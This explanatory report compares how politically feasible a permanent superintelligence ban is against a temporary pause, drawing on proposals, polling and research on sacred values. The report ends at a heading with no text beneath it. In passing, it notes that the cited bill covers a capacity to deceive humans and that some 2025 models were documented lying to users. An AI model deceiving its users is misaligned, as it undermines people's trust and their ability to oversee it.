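# Political feasibility of a permanent superintelligence ban compared with a temporary pause

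## What is the difference between a permanent ban, a conditional ban and a temporary pause?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human abilities. Several leading companies say they intend to build it. A loose movement of AI researchers, religious leaders and politicians of left and right wants governments to stop or delay them, citing risks from the loss of jobs and political freedom to human extinction. Some members want a permanent ban, some want a conditional ban that governments would lift once certain requirements were met, and some want a temporary pause of months or a few years. The difference matters because voters, legislators, companies and rival governments might accept one of these and reject another, and they may later abandon a limit they accept now.

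### Superintelligence and frontier AI

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". A ban on superintelligence would not cover systems that outperform people only at particular games, such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, or Google's AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as theoretical and a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning.

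Proposals differ in how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill against superintelligence on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The text they unveiled on 23 September set a higher threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary's wording would have banned AGI, meaning AI that only matches people, which most forecasters expect to arrive before superintelligence in the usual sense.

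Frontier AI, by contrast, already exists. The term covers the most capable general-purpose systems in use or in training at a given time. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) explains that companies and regulators use it to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. Which models qualify changes as newer ones are developed. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but has long since been surpassed.

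A law needs a more stable measure, and drafters usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply at 10^25 operations and above. Even this measure becomes less reliable over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations each year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point about the threshold they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

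### Three kinds of limit

A temporary pause is a halt meant to end, either on a fixed date or after a short, defined task. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments stepping in if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, under independent audit, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

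The open letter asks for a pause of "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum. Its standard of proof, taken from the criminal courts, would be hard to meet in that time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, partly concedes the problem. It says the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but defends the short term on political grounds, arguing that six months would not be long enough for foreign competitors to catch up.

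A conditional ban has no end date and stays in force until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute turned to this form in its next large campaign, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan must have "strong public buy-in". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national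 security adviser. The count on the institute's website has since passed 134,000.

"Not lifted before" makes scientific consensus and strong public buy-in necessary for ending the prohibition but not sufficient, so a government could comply with the statement and still keep the prohibition after both conditions were met. The drafters also didn't name anyone to decide whether a consensus exists or how much buy-in counts as strong. Reporters called the proposal a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both descriptions are defensible. A conditional ban forbids exactly what a permanent one would until its conditions are met, and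 the two differ only in what it takes to end them.

A permanent ban has neither an end date nor a stated condition for lifting it. The main American example is the prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would "permanently ban" developing and deploying superintelligence. Such a ban would stay in force unless a later Congress repealed it, as it could any other law.

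### What became of the 2023 letter

Six months later, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause had followed and Axios found the work "still charging ahead". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of much talk and many photo opportunities. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), he noted that no new laws had passed and that no major company had agreed to open its training data to scrutiny.

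The 2023 letter did change the conversation about AI. Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and the British government prepared a summit on frontier AI. Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the organizers had gained attention but lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the institute, was by then talking about "slowing down" AI, which Axios read as a quiet retreat from the original goal. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers, whose findings quote both the letter and the 2025 Statement.

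The episode is weak evidence that even a short pause is politically hopeless. The institute asked competing companies to stop voluntarily, with government action as a fallback, and it had no bill ready for a legislature to vote on. The companies may have balked at the pause's length, its breadth, or the prospect of stopping while a competitor carried on. Length is probably the least likely explanation, since six months is about as short a pause as anyone could request.

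### Duration and scope

A measure's scope is what it forbids, and its duration is how long it forbids it. The 2023 letter called for a short pause, but its scope was wide for the few companies it addressed, because it would have stopped training runs they were planning at the time. The Sanders–Casar prohibition is permanent, but it targets a kind of system that nobody has yet built, so, read narrowly, it would not cancel any work that companies currently have scheduled.

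The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and would also pause the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and had set clear rules. A senator who likes the prohibition but dislikes the pause might prefer permanence, or might prefer the measure that costs the industry less today. A raw comparison of support for the ban and the pause cannot distinguish between these reasons.

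*A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, begins with measures intended to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, which it equates with AGI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that would forbid training AI with more than 10^24 operations until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

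| | Stops frontier training now | Forbids superintelligence, which nobody has built |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to end on a date or after a short task | 2023 letter (at least six months); pause in the Sanders–Casar bill (until the new department has set rules) | *A Narrow Path* (twenty years) |
| No end date | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement (conditional) | 2025 Statement (conditional); prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill (permanent); Stop AI (permanent, with the bar lowered to AGI) |

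Two of these placements are rough. The twenty years in *A Narrow Path* are a target for how long the measures should work, which is not quite the same as an expiry date. Stop AI's ban might belong further to the left, because many commercial labs already say they are developing AGI, and a ban on developing it could cover much of their current work.

The best-known pause and the best-known bans differ in both target and duration, so a fair test of duration has to compare proposals within one column. In the right-hand column, the 2025 Statement and the Sanders–Casar prohibition can be compared because they have roughly the same target and differ mainly in whether they provide a way to lift the ban. The left-hand column allows no such comparison, because none of these proposals would permanently forbid frontier training.

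The distinction between the columns is also less firm than it looks in a table. When the Future of Life Institute launched the 2025 Statement, it presented the prohibition as compatible with continued progress on controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. Scher and colleagues offer their agreement as a way to implement the Statement, but their limit on training compute is lower than the amount used for some existing models. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. They reason that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so a cautious government should set the limit low. If they are right, a ban aimed only at superintelligence would also have to restrict other AI development, and would sacrifice more than it appears to.

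Similarly, a regulator who read the Sanders–Casar bill literally could find that its permanent ban already applied to products on sale. Roll Call reports that the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues list lying to users among the documented faults of models available in 2025.

### Adoption and durability

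Political feasibility also has two parts, adoption and durability. A measure is adopted when a legislature enacts it or a government signs it. Durability is how long the measure holds after that. For a temporary pause, durability has to mean holding until the planned end, since a six-month pause that ends after six months has worked as designed.

A measure can be easy to pass but hard to keep in place, or the reverse, because it affects different people at different times. A permanent ban on superintelligence takes little from anyone when it passes, because nobody can build it yet. The pressure comes later, when a company or government believes superintelligence is within reach and worth a fortune, and breaking or repealing the ban would be most profitable. By contrast, a broad halt to frontier training faces its fiercest opponents at the first vote. A short pause may pass because those opponents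 know they can wait it out.

The options also differ in what happens if lawmakers do nothing. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so supporters of a limit must win a second vote to keep it. Without such a clause, opponents must win a vote to remove the limit. Legislatures find it easier to do nothing than to act, which helps a permanent ban last. Under a conditional ban, the two sides instead try to influence whoever decides whether the conditions hold.

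Some invented figures show how far the two measures of feasibility can diverge. If a one-year pause has a 30 percent chance of adoption and always runs its full year once adopted, it yields 0.3 expected years of restraint. If a permanent ban of the same scope has a 3 percent chance of adoption and lasts fifteen years on average once adopted, it yields 0.45. The ban is a tenth as likely to pass, but it yields more expected restraint as long as it lasts more than ten years on average. This calculation leaves out whatever a pause might lead to after it ends, which could matter more than the pause itself.

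Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so people rely on one of two intuitions. The first is that a permanent ban must be harder to get than a pause, because it requires everyone to give up the possible benefits for good, on behalf of people not yet born and without knowing what scientists may learn. The second is that a permanent ban is clearer. "Never build this" is easy to understand and hard to game, because it has no expiry date to wait for and no safety test to weaken, so voters and rival states may support and trust it more readily than a promise to stop for a while.

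## What does the public say about a ban, a pause and safety rules?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities approve of almost every restriction pollsters describe, including a pause and a ban. When people have to choose between policies, though, they prefer safety rules to a ban by about three to one. No pollster appears to have asked the public to compare a permanent ban with a temporary pause of the same scope, so there is only limited, indirect evidence of how duration affects support.

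### The pace of AI

In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found 65 percent at the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent from a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Only 1 to 8 percent in these polls thought AI was moving too slowly.

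*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September the leaders of some frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast had hardly changed since February, but its partisan makeup may have. In the spring YouGov found the parties close together, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans choosing "too quickly". AP-NORC's September figures were 76 and 54 percent. Pollsters with different panels can differ by several points for non-political reasons, so this comparison alone would prove little. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a wide gap in September, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very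 serious. If restraint is becoming a Democratic cause, any limit on AI, permanent or temporary, will be harder to pass with votes from both parties.

In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News concluded from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll favored a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to move rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76 percent prioritized safety and 12 percent prioritized innovation. Questions like these compare caution with speed without naming a policy, so a voter who favors caution could still oppose every bill that comes before Congress.

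### Questions about stopping

Four pollsters asked more directly about halting development. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement, commissioned one survey of 2,000 adults a few weeks before it launched the Statement. The survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Respondents also rated arguments for and against building such systems.

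A few weeks earlier, the survey company Verasight had asked about a pause on AI systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks", a lower bar than superintelligence. The pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is the only one of these surveys that used the word "temporary" in the question.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, had likely voters choose between two policies at a time (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). The option it labeled a ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build any system more powerful than existing ones until research had proved such systems safe. In this report's terms, that is a conditional ban, and a very broad one, because it covers all new frontier AI and not just superintelligence.

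Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked adults which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to their view.

| What people were asked about | Poll | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | Bryson Gillette, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% |
| Build only once safe | Bryson Gillette, same survey | Develop it "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | About 34% |
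| | AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Ban on more powerful systems "for the time being", or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| | AI Policy Institute, same survey | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
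| Pause | Verasight, 30 July–4 Aug 2025, 1,509 adults | "Temporary pause" on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
| | Bryson Gillette, same survey | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| | Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026, adults | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" (one of four options) | 30% |
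| Slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Slow down (one of four options) | 47% |
| | Bryson Gillette, same survey | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters support |
| | Labow, 24–28 Sept 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64%, against 8% too slowly |
| Regulate | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
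| | Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Support for halting powerful AI until it is safe ranges from 21 to 82 percent in these results. Scope explains part of the spread, since the 82 percent figure is for machines smarter than humans and the 21 percent figure is for anything better than today's products. But the answer choices seem to matter more. Verasight and Bryson Gillette each asked about a pause by itself, and about two-thirds of respondents supported it. When Quinnipiac listed stopping as one of four options, 30 percent chose it and many more chose slowing down.

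### A worked example: data centers

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows this effect in a question about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. When voters chose between banning new data centers in their own community and letting companies build them with no AI-specific rules, they preferred the ban by 57 percent to 21 percent. Another version of the question changed only the alternative, letting companies build if their AI systems met guardrails such as safety requirements and support for displaced workers. Given that choice, 47 percent preferred the alternative and 38 percent preferred the ban.

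Support for the same ban fell 19 points because voters were offered a better alternative, regulated data centers. Voters who pick the ban over unregulated data centers, but do not pick it over regulated ones, see it as a second-best policy. At least 19 of every 100 voters must fit that description, a third of the ban's original supporters. The other 38 include people who would keep data centers out regardless of regulation.

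Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depended even more on the alternative. It was 63 percent against no regulation and 21 percent against guardrails, a drop of 42 points. So at least two-thirds of the ban's supporters chose it only because the alternative was to do nothing. It has fewer committed supporters than the data-center ban, perhaps because data centers also take up nearby land and power, which rules for AI systems do little to address.

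*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, interprets the ban's win over deregulation as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The numbers support that reading, but the ban's 63 percent still matters because legislatures often vote on one bill at a time. If a ban comes up while Congress has passed no other rules, many people who would have preferred guardrails may still support it. Opponents of the ban would therefore benefit from having a milder safety bill ready.

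A choice between a ban and guardrails also leaves out people who want both. A narrow ban is compatible with guardrails, since a country could forbid superintelligence and impose safety rules on all other AI. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a prohibition with a new department that would write rules. The institute's ban was so broad that it would have left little new frontier AI to regulate, so its 21 percent is a poor estimate of how many people would support a ban on superintelligence alone.

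A ban also divides the parties more than guardrails do. *The AI Safety Majority* describes partisan differences as negligible and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap between the parties in the study. But its toplines show a gap of 17 points when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, with 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans choosing the ban. When the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, the gap was only 5 points.

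### Never, or not yet

The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to measuring support for permanence. Its answer options included never developing superhuman AI and developing it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Thirty percent chose never. The firm reports that 64 percent were "not bought in", which combines both answers, so about 34 percent chose the conditional one. In a sample of 2,000, that four-point gap is barely outside the margin of error, so neither position has a clear lead.

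Those two groups would probably both accept a conditional ban. People who never want superintelligence would get a prohibition that might last indefinitely, and the rest would get the safety test they asked for. A permanent ban would satisfy the first group but might lose some of the second. It is uncertain how many, because a respondent who said "only after confirming" might not object to a law without an end date if Congress could repeal it later. "Should never be developed" is also an opinion about a technology, so it doesn't show which law the respondent would support. Some of the 30 percent may doubt that anyone could ever make such a system safe, and a convincing proof might change their minds.

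In the same survey, 67 percent called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to. At least 33 percent must therefore have accepted both reasons. Someone who believes that superintelligence might cure diseases or might kill everyone has an obvious reason to want it developed later and safely. This is the best argument in the polls that a conditional ban would be more popular than a permanent one, but it is inferred from what people value, and nobody has tested it by asking them to choose between the policies.

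Low trust could instead weaken support for a conditional ban, because someone has to decide when the condition has been met. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Voters who trust neither might prefer a ban that nobody has the authority to lift by declaring AI safe. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, international scientific organizations came first and technology companies fourth, but one in five respondents trusted nobody.

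Bryson Gillette also offered people the same choices about "expert-level AI", which would perform about as well as skilled professionals. About 57 percent were not bought in, compared with 64 percent for superhuman AI. But the description of superhuman AI was more alarming, because it told respondents that many researchers expect a jump from expert-level to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Still, the comparison is some evidence that a ban on superintelligence alone would be more popular than one that also covered expert-level AI. The polls offer no similar evidence about how long people want a ban to last.

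### Sponsors, samples and wording

Advocates such as the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, paid for some of these polls. A sponsor can influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. Other surveys suggest that this has not badly distorted the overall results. Verasight, which sponsored its own survey, found roughly the same support for a pause as Bryson Gillette did, and news organizations and universities with no ban to promote have also found widespread concern. The sponsor's choices matter more when people quote one result alone, such as the 82 percent who agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and leave out the 21 percent who chose a ban over guardrails.

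Another difficulty is that the AI Policy Institute drew its sample from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Weighting can give such a sample the right proportions of women, graduates or Trump voters, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences between volunteers and other people. The stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not include this risk. The institute points out that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's fieldwork, but less so about the use of volunteers, because YouGov uses a volunteer panel too.

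AP-NORC instead recruits its panel at random from the population. Its figure on the pace of AI was 64 percent and YouGov's was 65, so how panelists are recruited seems to make little difference on that question. It could make more difference on questions about bans, where opinions are less settled.

Some of the highest figures, including the 82 percent, come from asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, a habit called acquiescence, which inflates support for any proposal phrased as a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, agreement always meant more caution, so acquiescence could only raise support for caution. The statement about smarter-than-human AI also came directly after one that began by asserting "a serious risk of losing control of these systems", so respondents had just read an argument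 for agreeing.

The Bryson Gillette survey, which asked people to rate each approach separately, found something similar. More than a third of respondents must have supported both an immediate pause and slow, heavily regulated development. Those views are compatible, since a country could pause first and regulate afterward. Other answers are harder to reconcile. Among respondents who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. This group is small, but its answers suggest that people who say they support an approach in this kind of survey sometimes mean little more than that it sounds reasonable.

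Pollsters also differ in how much they tell people about the arguments against a policy. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause and gave no reason to oppose it. The AI Policy Institute described its ban without mentioning lost medical advances or foreign competition. When the institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, it included the objection that China might continue without restrictions, and 55 percent were in favor with 26 percent against. That was among its weaker results on oversight, even though shared standards are much milder than a ban. A ban presented with the same objection might well lose several points. Quinnipiac's 86 percent shows that people will accept slower development in general, which is easier to accept than a Chinese lead.

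Lastly, many people have not thought much about the subject. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 44 percent had barely or never used AI tools. Of the 67 percent who favored Verasight's pause, nearly half favored it only "somewhat". Politicians have less to fear from voters with mild views, and an advertising campaign could probably change those views. Learning more about AI would not necessarily make people drop their objections. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about AI's current abilities, and 72 percent of the high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. People who merely described themselves as experts were more favorable to development. News that makes AI more prominent could therefore strengthen support for a limit, at least until an organized opposition makes its case.

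### Opinion outside the United States

Nearly all of these results are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry after a series of warnings about AI's risks. As in America, though, we can't tell from people's worry which law they would accept.

China is a more serious gap, because any international limit would need its cooperation. American polls don't measure Chinese public opinion, and a survey in China would need careful interpretation, since respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The Chinese government also depends less on public approval than an elected one does, so even a reliable poll there would be weaker evidence of whether a ban could pass.

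### The missing experiment on duration

Comparing Verasight's 67 percent for a pause with Bryson Gillette's 30 percent for "never" doesn't show whether permanence raises or lowers support, because the polls differed in more than the length of the ban. Verasight asked people to favor or oppose a single policy, while Bryson Gillette offered several positions to choose from, and the two described different systems to different people. A simple experiment that varied only the length of a ban could measure the effect, but none appears to have been published.

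Researchers would assign each respondent at random to read about one of four laws:

| | Ends after five years unless Congress renews it | No end date |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbids training any AI more powerful than today's** | Temporary, wide | Permanent, wide |
| **Forbids only AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks** | Temporary, narrow | Permanent, narrow |

Everyone would then be asked the same question: do they support or oppose the law? Comparing the column averages would give the effect of duration, and comparing the row averages would give the effect of scope. Because each person is assigned a version at random, the groups should not differ systematically in party, age or anything else except the wording they read.

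The design can also show whether duration matters more for one kind of law than the other. People might accept a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they have never used, but reject a permanent freeze on ordinary AI tools, which they would like to see improve. The gap in support between permanent and temporary laws would then be large for ordinary AI tools and small for superintelligence. An advocate who looked only at the average gap would wrongly conclude that permanence is mildly unpopular for both.

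The sample would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose that 60 percent truly support the temporary laws and 55 percent the permanent ones. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of people needed for each duration is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530,

or about 3,060 in all. A survey of 2,000 people could reliably detect only a gap of about six points. Showing that the gap differs by five points between wide and narrow laws is much harder and would take about 12,000 respondents, because that estimate depends on four small groups instead of two large ones.

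The researchers could make the results more useful by adding a third column for a law that stays in force until independent scientists agree that the technology is safe, as the 2025 Statement proposes. They could also ask each person to choose between the assigned law and mandatory guardrails, since offering guardrails affected support for the data-center ban. Finally, they should ask how long respondents expect the law to last. Some people may see little difference between the two laws because they assume that Congress will renew a five-year ban or soon repeal a permanent one.

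The researchers could also test whether support lasts by surveying the same people some months later. They could tell everyone that a company was ready to build a superintelligence that promised new cancer treatments, then ask those who had read about a permanent ban whether Congress should repeal it, and those who had read about the five-year version whether Congress should let it expire. If the permanent ban started with less support but kept more of it, public opinion would make a pause easier to pass and a ban easier to keep.

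## Do absolute prohibitions win more committed support than temporary ones?

One argument for demanding a permanent ban is that it would attract more committed supporters than a pause, even if fewer. Psychologists have good evidence that people who treat a value as absolute resist incentives to compromise on it. They have much less evidence that a campaign can lead people to treat a value as absolute by demanding something permanent, and one of the largest American protest movements of the last century formed around a limited demand.

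The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold an absolute value work harder for it than people who merely prefer one policy to another.
2. Superintelligence is, or could become, something that people reject absolutely.
3. A permanent ban expresses that rejection, while a temporary pause concedes that superintelligence is acceptable in principle.
4. Therefore a campaign for a permanent ban will mobilize people better than a campaign for a pause.

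Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the extra effort makes up for the supporters whom a permanent ban drives away.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred, or protected, when people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Someone with a strong preference for keeping a forest might reject a timber company's offer as too low, but someone who holds the forest sacred thinks no offer could justify felling it.

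In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that values people refuse to trade come from rules about how to act rather than from weighing consequences. In five studies, they asked people about a range of values, or asked what they would pay to prevent a harm. People who refused to trade a value also tended to think a small violation was as bad as a large one, to care especially about their own part in it, and to feel morally obliged to act. They got angry at the thought of a trade and tended to deny that one would ever be necessary. The pattern held even when the experimenters couldn't know which values participants were answering about, so a wish to look principled can't fully explain it. Lim and Baron found the same attitudes among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

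People's concern with their own part in a wrong could matter a great deal for AI. Baron and Spranca asked, for example, whether it is wrong to buy stock in an offending company when another buyer would take it anyway. An American who thought it wrong to take part in building superintelligence, even if others would build it anyway, would want the United States to stay out even if China went ahead. That person would be less persuaded by the prospect of a Chinese lead, one of the most common objections to an American ban.

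### Are absolutists more committed?

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied whether threats to a sacred value make people more willing to campaign. They recruited 127 undergraduates from political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo trade-offs, which put a price on something sacred, such as votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The taboo trade-offs provoked more outrage, 4.48 compared with 2.68 on a seven-point scale.

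The students also rated their willingness to help fight a fictitious ballot measure that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of trade-offs and half afterward. Liberals who answered first averaged 4.35 out of 7, and those who read the list first averaged 5.68. For conservatives the figures were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who saw little wrong with selling adoption rights, or to socialists, who were already keen to help. Thinking about the sale of something sacred can therefore make people say they are more willing to campaign, at least for a few minutes.

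Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise over matters such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. Absolutists, who ruled out a trade for peace no matter how great the benefit to their people, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

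Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful compromise, such as an Israeli withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank and Gaza. The second added a material benefit, in one case a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The material benefit reduced opposition among non-absolutists but increased anger and support for violent resistance among absolutists.

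This is good evidence for the first premise, because everyone in the study opposed compromise and the absolutists differed from the others only in how they held that view. The participants also had a direct interest in the dispute. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts such surveys with the more common practice of studying American college student volunteers. If opponents of superintelligence resemble the absolutists in this study, offering them a share of a company's profits would only make them angrier.

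Absolutists may also be less sensitive to how a question is worded. Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental dilemmas and described the outcomes as either gains or losses. This framing strongly affected people with few protected values but made no difference to those with strong ones, who were also more likely to feel a duty to act. Such supporters would be valuable, because many people stopped supporting a broad AI ban once pollsters offered safety rules instead.

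However, none of these researchers varied what a campaign asked for. They compared people who already held a sacred value with people who didn't, or reminded people of one they held. A permanent ban might attract existing absolutists without creating new ones, and the same people might work almost as hard for a conditional ban.

Whether a permanent ban would attract more volunteers than a conditional one depends on volunteering rates that nobody has measured, but invented rates can illustrate the tradeoff. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 30 of every 100 people want superintelligence never built and 34 want it built only once it is safe. Suppose 10 percent of the "never" group would volunteer for a permanent ban but only 6 percent for a conditional one. Asking for permanence then gains 1.2 volunteers per 100 people, but it loses any volunteers from the "only once safe" group. If 2 percent of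 that group would have volunteered for a conditional ban, the loss is about 0.7 and the permanent ban attracts more volunteers overall. If 4 percent would have, the loss is about 1.4 and it attracts fewer.

A permanent ban might also appeal to people because it seems to remove the danger altogether. Baron (2003), in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, reviews experiments in which people preferred eliminating a small risk to making a bigger cut in a large one. He sees the same preference in the Delaney clause, a 1958 American law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer, however slight the risk. But the preference was fragile, since in one study people chose the treatment that cured more patients once they knew the total number of cancer cases. Liking the idea of zero risk also takes much less commitment than giving up weekends to campaign for it.

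### Does a pause concede too much?

A person who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence can ask companies to stop for six months without contradicting that view, just as an opponent of the death penalty can ask for a stay of execution. But a pause could still look like a concession, and another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues gives some support to that worry.

In one study, some of the 228 participants were told about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on the hospital's other needs. When the director quickly chose to save Johnny, outrage averaged 1.51 out of 7. When he saved Johnny after long and difficult thought, it averaged 3.43. Participants seemed to blame him for weighing a child's life against money at all, even though they approved of his choice. By analogy, a government that paused AI to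 work out whether superintelligence was worth the risk could offend people who think that question should never be considered.

Other participants read a version in which the director had one liver for two dying boys. They were less outraged when he took his time (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37). Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value against another, and deliberation shows respect for both.

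Superintelligence could look like either kind of choice, depending on what people think a ban would sacrifice. Someone who thinks it would sacrifice only company profits sees a pause for reflection as treating human survival as negotiable. But many Americans see good reasons both for and against building superintelligence, and they may be thinking of future patients it could save. They would then see lives at stake either way, and might find a pause more responsible than a permanent ban. The third premise therefore holds for some audiences but not others.

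### Is superintelligence sacred to anyone yet?

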